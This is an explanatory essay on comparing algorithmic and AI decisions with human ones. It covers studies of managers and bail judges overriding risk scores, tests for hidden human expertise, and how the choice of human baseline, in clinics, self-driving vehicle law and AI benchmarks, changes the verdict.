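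A broken leg is also nearly decisive and easy for anyone to check, whereas most hunches are neither. Suppose a formula is right about 80 people in 100, and 4 of its 20 errors involve something like a broken leg. An observer who corrects those 4 and otherwise accepts the formula gets 84 right. But suppose the observer also overrides the formula's predictions for 12 of the other 96 people, on hunches that are no better than chance at spotting its errors. The formula was right about 80 of those 96, so on average 10 of the 12 overrides spoil a correct prediction and only 2 fix a wrong one. The observer ends up with 76 right, fewer than the formula alone, despite catching every broken leg.

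If a formula's yes-or-no prediction has an 80% chance of being right, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favor, and an observer's hunch must shift those odds by more than a factor of 4 to justify reversing it. A judgment from demeanor shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.2, so it would almost never be enough. A gut feeling like the Flemish doctors', with a factor of about 22, would sometimes be enough, though part of its strength came from symptoms a formula could also use.

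The case for human discretion is stronger where the formula is unreliable. Kahneman and Klein write that a good formula needs, among other things, a large set of similar cases, an outcome that people can measure reliably, and conditions that won't soon change. An employer filling a new kind of job may have none of these.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Real broken-leg cases exist, and the practical question is what share of overrides they account for. Researchers can investigate this by checking how overrides turn out.

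In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call center work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The firms worried most about turnover because the median worker left after 99 days, and many had spent weeks of that time in paid training.

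Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. But managers often overruled it, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. On average they made 22% of the exceptions possible given the applicants and the number of openings.

Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires. They should have made better ones if they overruled it only when they knew something important. Workers hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher left about 6% sooner, even after Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for location and the mix of applicants. Among applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month, greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

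Among the roughly one quarter of workers whose output per hour the firms recorded, those hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive. This counts against the argument that some people are worth hiring even if they leave early, because they work faster. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that the data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after every green one had turned the job down. This is less likely, though still possible, because the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every opening.

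These managers had little chance to get better at judging applicants. They worked in human resources and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they could easily miss how their exceptions turned out. Hoffman and colleagues caution that discretion may be more useful in complex jobs, or where managers work alongside the people they hire.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city. The judges decide whether a defendant should go free until trial. An algorithm scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. By law, the judges may consider only this risk, so it is unusually clear what an accurate decision would be.

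The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. Some overrides may reflect only how lenient or strict a judge is. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They had to estimate part of this comparison, because nobody can see how a detained defendant would have behaved.

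About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to somewhat more misconduct in total, since more people would have been free, but a group selected for low risk should have had a clearly lower rate than everyone together.

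The judges mostly decided before they saw the defendant. They read a written report, then announced the decision at a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, typically without asking the defendant anything. The study is therefore strong evidence about how judges use their discretion when they work from a file, but it provides little evidence about what a judge might learn from a long conversation.

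The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. The better judges had similar experience to the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. The one clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

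The better judges seem to have useful information. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the facts the original algorithm used. The better judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse. Whatever else the weaker judges considered was therefore making their decisions worse. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to require bail payments, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

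That reaction makes sense because judges can see when a defendant they released commits a violent crime, but not whether one they detained would have behaved well. Pressure from voters doesn't seem to improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little.

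It would be hard to let only the better judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify them reliably, even with several years of data. The facts those judges say they rely on, mental illness and lack of money, are also common among defendants, unlike the rare "broken leg" that an algorithm misses. A court could record both and add them to the algorithm.

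Doctors' decisions to override guidelines also have a mixed record. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. In another study, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, possibly because they had better information.

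### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can do worse than an algorithm overall and still know something it doesn't. Comparing accuracy won't reveal this, so Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that looks for the extra information directly. It works like this:

1. Collect past cases, each with the facts the algorithm uses, the expert's forecast and the outcome.
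2. Pair up cases that look the same to the algorithm, or as similar as possible.
3. Count the expert's errors.
4. For each pair, flip a coin. On heads, swap the expert's two forecasts. Then count the errors again.
5. Repeat step 4 many times and see how often the shuffled forecasts do as well as the real ones.

Suppose an expert's forecasts are swapped between pairs of patients who look identical to the algorithm. If the expert knows only the facts the algorithm has, which patient gets the correct forecast is a matter of luck, and swapping should not increase the errors on average. If swapping nearly always increases the errors, the expert was telling apart patients whom the algorithm could not.

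In a hypothetical case, a doctor has decided whom to admit from eight pairs of patients. The two patients in each pair have identical test results, and exactly one of them turns out to need hospital care.

| Number of pairs | What the doctor did | Errors | Errors if every pair is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Admitted only the patient who needed it | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | Admitted only the patient who did not need it | 2 | 0 |
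| 1 | Admitted both | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made three errors. Swapping by coin flip would give eight on average, because each of the first seven pairs is equally likely to produce no errors or two, and the last pair always produces one. To do at least as well as the doctor, the coin flips would have to get at least six of the first seven pairs right. This happens in 8 of the 128 equally likely outcomes, a chance of 1 in 16. The doctor probably has some skill, but eight pairs are too few to be sure.

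Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. By one measure, it was better than the doctors. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions were correct in 55% of cases. A decision was judged by whether the patient went on to need urgent treatment, die or return to the hospital within a month. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct in 60% of cases and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

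The doctors nevertheless had information that the score left out. Among 500 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have increased the errors in 21 pairs, reduced them in 2, and made no difference in the other 477. If the doctors had no extra information, a split at least this favorable to them would occur about once in 30,000 tries.

That is overwhelming evidence that the information exists, but the information had only a small effect. Each harmful swap adds two errors and each helpful one removes two, so random swapping would add 19 errors on average among these 1,000 patients. The doctors' extra knowledge raised accuracy by only about two percentage points within these pairs, partly because they admitted nearly everyone and so rarely treated two similar patients differently.

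The test also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome, but admitting a patient might prevent the emergency that would have justified the admission. And it needs cases that look alike to the algorithm. These are easy to find when the algorithm uses nine facts, but very hard to find when an AI system reads a patient's whole record, because hardly any two records match.

The test also doesn't show what the experts know. The bleeding score doesn't include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a doctor can ask whether the patient takes them. Part of the doctors' advantage may have come from questions like this. If so, a hospital could get much of the benefit by adding the answer to the formula, though someone would still have to think of the question.

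## Which human performance to compare with

A claim that an AI system is "better than people" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which people, and under what conditions they work. The risk score for patients with bleeding did better, by one measure, than the doctors treating them, but it might have done worse than the country's best specialist, or than the same doctors using the score.

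Supporters of AI deciders need to choose a human baseline as much as their opponents do. Some legal scholars argue that people have a right to a human decision. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) discusses a common reply, the "Better Decision Argument", which holds that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Even if this reply is correct, a court can't apply it without knowing which human decision the machine has to improve on.

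### Seven baselines in one clinic

Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients, 10 of whom are ill. Missing an ill patient does 10 units of harm, and a false alarm, which sends a healthy patient for needless tests, does 1. The clinician on duty has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and so misses 2 of the 10 ill patients and raises false alarms about 9 of the 90 healthy ones:

cost = (2 × 10) + (9 × 1) = 29

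An AI system with a sensitivity of 0.88 and the same specificity misses 1.2 ill patients on average and has a cost of 21. The best clinician in the region, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, has a cost of 9.5. The table adds other humans the clinic could compare the AI system with. All the figures are invented.

| Baseline | Who that is in this clinic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost | The AI system (cost 21) is |
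|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal human | A clinician who never makes a mistake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Worse |
| Best human | The best clinician in the region | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 | Worse |
| Qualified expert | A typical specialist in the illness | 0.90 | 0.92 | 17.2 | Worse |
| People with the best available tool | The clinician on duty, using the AI system | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | Worse |
| Whole institution | The clinician on duty, and an equally good colleague who re-examines everyone sent home | 0.96 | 0.81 | 21.1 | About equal |
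| Average person | The average clinician who does this job nationally | 0.84 | 0.90 | 25 | Better |
| Current practice | The clinician on duty | 0.80 | 0.90 | 29 | Better |

The AI system performs the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on the baseline. The baseline that matters to patients is whoever would see them without the AI system. If that is the clinician on duty, the AI system prevents 8 units of harm per 100 patients. If it is the best clinician in the region, the AI system adds 11.5 units. If the clinic closes at night and nobody would see these patients, all 10 ill ones would go untreated, causing 100 units of harm, most of which the AI system prevents.

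The clinic might also split the work, with the best clinician seeing some patients and the clinician on duty seeing the rest. Together they do better than the AI system only if the best clinician sees more than about 41% of the patients. One person might manage that in one clinic, but not in every clinic in the region.

The ranking of the clinician on duty, the AI system and the best clinician does not depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, because each is at least as good as the one before on both measures. The second opinion's rank does depend on this, because it catches more ill patients but nearly doubles the false alarms. If a miss did 20 units of harm instead of 10, the harm would be 25.1 units with the two clinicians and 33 with the AI system. The figures for the second opinion assume that the two clinicians make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to overlook the same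 patients, the colleague helps less.

### Ideal, best and qualified humans

Many people use an ideal human as the baseline without noticing, though hardly anyone openly proposes one. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, points out that tests of AI use real people, who are often mediocre, while debates about replacing doctors tend to feature a highly skilled doctor with an excellent bedside manner. His example is a study that took 195 questions people had asked doctors on Reddit and put them to an early version of ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Collins read the answers and found that the doctors' averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. One doctor replied to someone who feared pancreatic cancer only by asking why they thought they had it.

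Those doctors are a fair baseline for someone whose only other source of advice is Reddit, but a poor one for a patient with an appointment, whose doctor has more time and can examine them.

The best argument for an ideal baseline is that some mistakes are too serious to accept just because people also make them. In *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, the business professor Mark McNeilly generally opposes judging AI against perfection, but makes exceptions for air safety, nuclear power, some medical procedures and criminal sentencing. High stakes are a good reason to demand fewer errors, but no flawless pilot or judge is available, and refusing a safer system because it is imperfect leaves the more dangerous one in place.

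Comparing AI with the best human is better justified, because the best human exists. If one clinician can get the cost down to 9.5, others might learn to do the same, and a hospital that settles for an AI system at 21 may be giving up too early on improving its clinicians. But until the others learn, most patients will see a clinician who does worse than the best one.

A qualified expert is closer to what patients and courts normally expect. The main difficulty is that a qualification does not guarantee skill at the particular task. Police officers and judges detect lies about as badly as everyone else, so an "expert" baseline for reading demeanor would be no higher than a baseline for the general public. In medicine, experience sometimes improved gut feelings, but not always.

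### The average human and the available one

In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen proposes rating an AI system and the unaided people who usually do a task on the same measure, and using the AI wherever its average result is better. He argues that top experts are too few to serve every village, so the best human is irrelevant to most people, while software can reach all of them.

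Nielsen's main example is driving. In insurance data from Swiss Re, Waymo's self-driving cars had 0.08 bodily injury claims per million miles, 93% fewer than the 1.09 for human-driven cars. He assumes that deaths would fall by the same share and that this would hold worldwide. He admits that the data may not apply to deaths, and applying it to India's roads is a larger extrapolation.

The strongest objection to Nielsen's baseline is that a national average may not match the alternative anyone actually has. The AI system in the clinic example does better than the average clinician, but a hospital that used it to replace typical specialists would harm its patients. Averages can also hide a change in who gets hurt, since a system could make fewer mistakes overall but more about one group. The baseline also assumes people work unaided, which is odd when they normally use software and reference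 books.

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, proposed a more local comparison in One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*. He would ask whether the best AI available at a given time and place would do better than the best human actually able to help there. He thought an experienced co-founder gives better business advice than a chatbot, but most people with an idea for a company don't have one. McNeilly's "Best Available Human Option" is much the same but also takes account of cost. When McNeilly's neighbors disagreed about how to share the bill for repaving their road, he asked an AI because a lawyer's advice would have cost him about as much as the paving.

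Mollick notes that many people who need a doctor, teacher or therapist have no one available. Comparing AI with having no one can set the bar dangerously low, because a village without a doctor still has other options, such as traveling to a hospital or waiting to see if the illness passes, and a chatbot that wrongly reassures someone could be worse than no advice. When GPT-4 was the leading model, Mollick did not think AI could provide health care, education or therapy well or safely. Models have improved greatly since then, but anyone using this baseline still has to check what people do when no one is available.

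The current-practice baseline is close to Mollick's, but it compares the AI with whoever would normally handle the case, who may not be the best person available. Its weakness is that current practice may be bad for reasons that are easy to fix. An employer that relies on unstructured interviews might buy an AI tool because it predicts job performance somewhat better, when structured interviews might predict it better still without any AI.

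### People with tools, and institutions

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI researchers to test how well people and AI work together, instead of focusing on whether AI alone beats people alone. They argue that solo tests steer developers toward systems that replace workers. These tests also give developers little reason to build systems that ask useful questions or admit uncertainty, since most tests reward a confident answer. The researchers would keep cheap solo tests for screening, use simulated users during development, and bring in real participants before deployment. They agree that self-driving cars still need thorough testing on their own.

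Tests with people are slow and expensive, though Kulveit and colleagues consider them worthwhile. A harder problem is that the result depends on how people use the tool. They describe a study of creative work in which feedback from a language model brought non-experts' work closer to expert quality, but letting the model write most of the content made experts' work worse. People with a tool can also do worse than the tool alone, as doctors with a language model did in the 2023 diagnosis experiment. The clinic example assumes that the clinician on duty would do slightly better with the AI system than the system does alone, which a hospital would have to test.

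Courts and hospitals also rarely rely on one person's judgment. A patient can get a second opinion and a defendant can appeal, and McNeilly recommends such layers of checks when the stakes are high. Comparing an AI system with a lone judge would be misleading if a higher court would have corrected many of the judge's errors. But checks raise the human baseline only to the extent that they catch errors, and appeals do little to correct mistakes about demeanor because of how appeal courts treat findings on credibility.

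An AI system can have the same checks. If the AI system saw the clinic's patients first and the colleague still re-examined everyone it would send home, the cost would be 19.5, compared with 21.1 for the two clinicians. This again assumes that the AI system and the colleague make unrelated mistakes. A comparison is unfair to the side that lacks checks, whether that is a bare AI system compared with a whole hospital or a clinician working alone compared with an AI system that has a review team.

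### Real options and unattainable ones

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the nirvana approach to public policy, in which people compare an existing arrangement with an ideal and conclude that it is inefficient because it falls short. Demsetz preferred to compare real arrangements with each other, as the extracts in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) show. He was criticizing an argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who, according to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, had shown how free markets might produce too little innovation, then assumed that government intervention would improve matters. Demsetz agreed that ideal intervention might help, but Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would.

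In debates about AI, the error of comparing a real option with an ideal one can favor either side. A critic makes it by rejecting a clinic's AI system because it misses 12% of ill patients, even though the clinician on duty misses 20%. An enthusiast makes it by listing real judges' mistakes and then assuming that an AI judge would work as well in every courtroom as it did in testing. People are poor at detecting lies from demeanor, but a court can't use a machine that does better until one exists.

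Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach encourages three fallacies, and each has a counterpart in comparisons between AI and humans. An employer commits the "grass greener" fallacy if it assumes that hiring software must be good because recruiters are bad at hiring. It commits the fallacy of the free lunch if it forgets what the software costs to install, check and repair. A hospital commits the "people could be different" fallacy if it plans for doctors who read every AI warning with full attention at four in the morning.

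He did allow comparison with an ideal that isn't itself an option, provided that every real option is compared with it. The clinic example ranks the options this way, by how far each falls short of a clinician who never makes a mistake.

It is not always obvious which options are feasible. A health service can't have its best clinician see everyone this year, but over ten years it could perhaps train many others to perform nearly as well. Anyone who proposes a better human alternative, or proposes waiting for a better AI system, should therefore say who would pay for it and when it would be ready.

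People's opinions also depend on whether they think about human or AI decisions first. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes research that asked people about the risk of discrimination in public-sector hiring. People who first thought about the limitations of human decisions viewed AI more favorably, and those who first considered AI decisions became more critical of human decision-makers. A speech that opens with a long list of human errors can therefore make an AI system look good before anyone has tested it.

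### Choosing a baseline for the question

No single baseline suits every purpose, and much of the disagreement about baselines disappears once people say what they want to decide.

Anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI system should compare it with current practice, because that is what people will get otherwise, and with any better feasible alternative. The clinic's AI system passes the comparison with the clinician on duty, but a manager who stops there would miss the less harmful option of giving the clinician the system as a tool. The same system could also be right for a rural clinic at night but wrong for a teaching hospital with specialists on every shift.

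A claim that AI is superhuman concerns the limits of human ability, so it should be tested against top experts who have enough time and a reason to try hard. The emergency-room study of OpenAI's o1 model was informative, but its two senior doctors can't represent the best that people can do.

Courts judge fault against a standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful and competent person would have done in the same situation. If they used the best expert as the standard, nearly every professional would be at fault for something. If they used the average person, they would excuse any carelessness that was common enough, such as glancing at a phone while driving.

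An AI system can therefore do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has far fewer crashes than human drivers, but one of the cars runs a red light and injures a cyclist. The fleet may still be well worth having on the road, but a careful driver would have stopped, and the cyclist has a strong case for compensation despite the fleet's good record.

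### The careful and competent driver

British law on self-driving vehicles uses two baselines. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which should aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for road safety to be better with them than "it would otherwise be". The first baseline is a standard of reasonable care, and the second is current practice across the whole road network.

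A self-driving vehicle can meet either aim without meeting the other. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and that drunk, distracted and reckless drivers cover 10% of the distance but have 50 of the crashes. Careful drivers have the other 50 over 90% of the distance, so they would have about 56 over the full distance. A self-driving vehicle that had 70 would make the roads safer if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would be more dangerous than a careful driver. One that had 50 would be safer than a careful driver, but total crashes could still rise if cheap driverless taxis drew enough people off trains and buses.

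The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier consulted on three possible standards. A self-driving vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, and the Commissions left the choice to the government.

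The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes holding automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and no higher. It points out that this standard is already above that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired. The Department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes.

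Evidence from the United States partly supports the critics. In 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to the company's research. The Department for Transport takes this to suggest that current vehicles do better than the average driver, but warns that the evidence comes from a single operator abroad. Under the invented crash figures above, a vehicle with 85% fewer crashes than average would also be much safer than a careful driver. A standard set at the careful driver's level might therefore not push such a company to improve, though it could still keep out a weaker competitor.

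The consultation also mentions one operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver", who never gets distracted or tired. The Department suggests that this driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions. If so, the word "ideal" makes the baseline sound harder to reach than it is, since plenty of people drive attentively most of the time. A driver who never crashed would be a much higher baseline.

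Under one of the draft principles, comparisons should use data from similar places and circumstances, and from drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules. Ordinary crash records cover all drivers, so someone would have to estimate how often careful ones crash.

The Department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically reliable crash rates, and crashes can be counted only after the government has authorized the vehicle. The draft therefore concentrates on behavior that an examiner can test in advance, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would compare the vehicle with someone who drives well enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

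This approach assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver in tests will crash as rarely as one. The assumption is plausible, but a vehicle could drive smoothly, obey every sign and still misread an object that no human would. The Act requires yearly monitoring of the vehicles' performance, which should eventually show whether the assumption holds. Tests of behavior are more obviously suited to judging fault, and the Department expects them to help determine whether a vehicle's driving fell below the standard in a particular collision.

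Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that it was still a draft when members of Parliament debated self-driving vehicles on 25 November 2026. The Institute of the Motor Industry objects that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these vehicles. This worry is reasonable, because an excellent driving system may fail if a technician refits its sensors at the wrong angle. Safety therefore depends on all the people and organisations around the vehicle, which a baseline about drivers does not cover.

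### Human baselines in AI evaluation

AI researchers need a human baseline to claim that a model has reached or passed human level, and they often choose one carelessly. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines and concluded that their methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure reliably how people and AI differ. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the main faults from that review: samples that are small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

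Uncertainty about the human average can be enough to undermine a claim that a model outperforms experts. Suppose 20 experts average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all such experts then runs from about 63% to 77%. A model that scores 75% has beaten the average of these 20 people but may not have beaten that of the whole profession.

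Testing people and AI on different items can unintentionally bias the comparison. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioral experiments for AI agents, takes nearly all of its human scores from published studies instead of having people do its own versions of the tasks. Its images for a visual recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would likely score higher on them than the published baseline, and the comparison makes the AI look better than it should. The paper discloses this and describes plans to collect new human data for all ten tasks.

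The choice of people matters even when the study is careful. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compares its models with 300 senior medical students in the Chinese province of Shandong. The students answered questions from the same 1,737-item test as the models, with six students per question. This design avoids several common faults, and the paper calls the result a medical-student reference. But a reader who sees only "human baseline" could easily assume that the humans were psychiatrists.

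Better reporting would prevent such misunderstandings. Wei and colleagues turned their criteria into a checklist for researchers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and justify another point of reference.

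A low human score sometimes reflects a problem with the answer key. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine well-known AI tests, mostly about social and moral judgment. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. When deciding whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below chance. A model that scored 90% on such a test might only have learned to predict the test designers' opinions, even though it would seem to be well above human level.

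For claims about general intelligence, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to an American high school diploma. The people and the AI system would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Researchers would then report what percentage of the sample the system beats at each of ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A single average would hide differences between abilities, since a system could beat 95% of people at one and 20% at another.

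Romero and colleagues want to go further and use the whole world's population. They put the difficulty of a question on a logarithmic scale:

level = −log(share of people who would answer correctly)

On a base-10 scale, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. A suitable base is estimated separately for each ability. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so a language model estimates how everyone else would do, using the results from groups that have been tested and facts about the people in them. The scale makes different tests comparable, but it depends on an AI's estimates for people who never took them.

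Both proposals can help track what AI can do in general, but neither is much use to a hospital, which needs to compare a system with doctors rather than with the adult population. Burnell and colleagues make the same point about their own proposal, and say that anyone who deploys a system must also test it on the work it will do.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), by contrast, compared AI models with top experts at choosing and interpreting experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, with the same computing budget as the models and the same AI agent to write and run the code. The baseline for each task was the best expert's attempt.

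Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better than this baseline. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as the model to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The test was demanding because it compared the model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt.

But the best of a few experts is not the best in the world. If each expert attempted one task, there were three attempts per task on average. The best of three people chosen at random from a profession ranks, on average, above 75% of it, and the best of ten ranks above about 91%. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower the baseline by recruiting more or fewer people. Burnell and colleagues avoid using the top score in a sample for a related reason: its uncertainty is hard to measure.

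TasteVal also barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. That rule makes sense for testing whether a model has better research judgment than people. A laboratory deciding how to organize its research would need a different baseline, because its researchers can ask the model for advice.

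## Why fair comparisons are hard to measure

A court comparing an algorithm with its own judges needs a way to count each side's mistakes. It may have thousands of past decisions on file, but those decisions also determined which mistakes would be discovered.

### Outcomes nobody can see

Suppose a judge decided 100 bail cases, and researchers later ran an algorithm on the same files. These invented figures show what they would know:

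| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Defendants | Rearrested before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 60 | 9 |
| Release | Jail | 15 | 5 |
| Jail | Release | 10 | Unknown |
| Jail | Jail | 15 | Unknown |

Police rearrested 14 of the 75 people the judge released, or 19%. The algorithm would have released 70 people. We know the outcome for 60 of them, but the judge jailed the other 10. The algorithm's rearrest rate would be 13% if none of those 10 would have been rearrested, and 27% if all of them would have been. The algorithm could therefore be better or worse than the judge, and collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't show which.

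The selective labels problem is that outcomes exist only for the cases that past decision-makers let through, such as defendants whom judges released. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This assumption makes the algorithm look safer than it is if judges jailed people for good reasons that the records leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

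In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) avoided part of the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. If cases reach judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 are later rearrested, and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100, of whom 14 are. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm choose 10 more people to jail. Because all 90 were released, the researchers know which of them were rearrested. If 6 of the algorithm's 10 were, 12 rearrests remain among the 80 still free, which is slightly better than the strict judge's 14 at the same release rate.

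In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the judges might have been pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial inequity. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

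The comparison by leniency works only if cases reach judges nearly at random, since a strict judge who gets the hardest cases will look worse than they are. Lenient and strict judges must also be about equally good at noticing what the records leave out. The algorithm in the example starts with people the lenient judge has already screened, so if that judge is unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, the algorithm gets some of the credit.

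The method can show what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge did, but not how people the judges jailed would have behaved if released. Any simulation that frees them has to estimate their behavior, so the 41.9% figure probably depends more on assumptions than the comparison with a strict judge does.

### Randomizing the advice

An experiment can remove some of these assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. A simple formula scores an arrestee's risk from age and criminal history, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the researchers chose at random whether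 the judge saw the recommendation.

Nobody knows how many people who got cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. Randomization makes this manageable because the two groups of arrestees are alike on average. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and N of them would behave well if released, where N is unknown but the same for both groups.

| | Released | Released and rearrested | Released and behaved well | Given cash bail unnecessarily |
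|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the recommendation | 700 | 140 | 560 | N − 560 |
| Judge with the recommendation | 680 | 125 | 555 | N − 555 |

With the recommendation, the judge makes 15 fewer mistaken releases and imposes 5 more unnecessary cash bails. That is 10 fewer mistakes in total, whatever N is.

In the real experiment, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen them and in 25% when the judge had, but the judge did not become better at telling who would commit a new crime. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on AI in criminal justice and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

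It is harder to establish whether the algorithm would do better alone, because it never decided a case by itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst it could have done. In the first table above, only the 25 cases where the judge and the algorithm disagree affect the comparison. The algorithm was wrong about 10 of the 15 people whom only it would have jailed, and the judge was wrong about the other 5. The algorithm could have been wrong about any number of the 10 people whom only the judge jailed, from none to all. Overall, it would have made between 5 fewer and 15 more mistakes than the judge.

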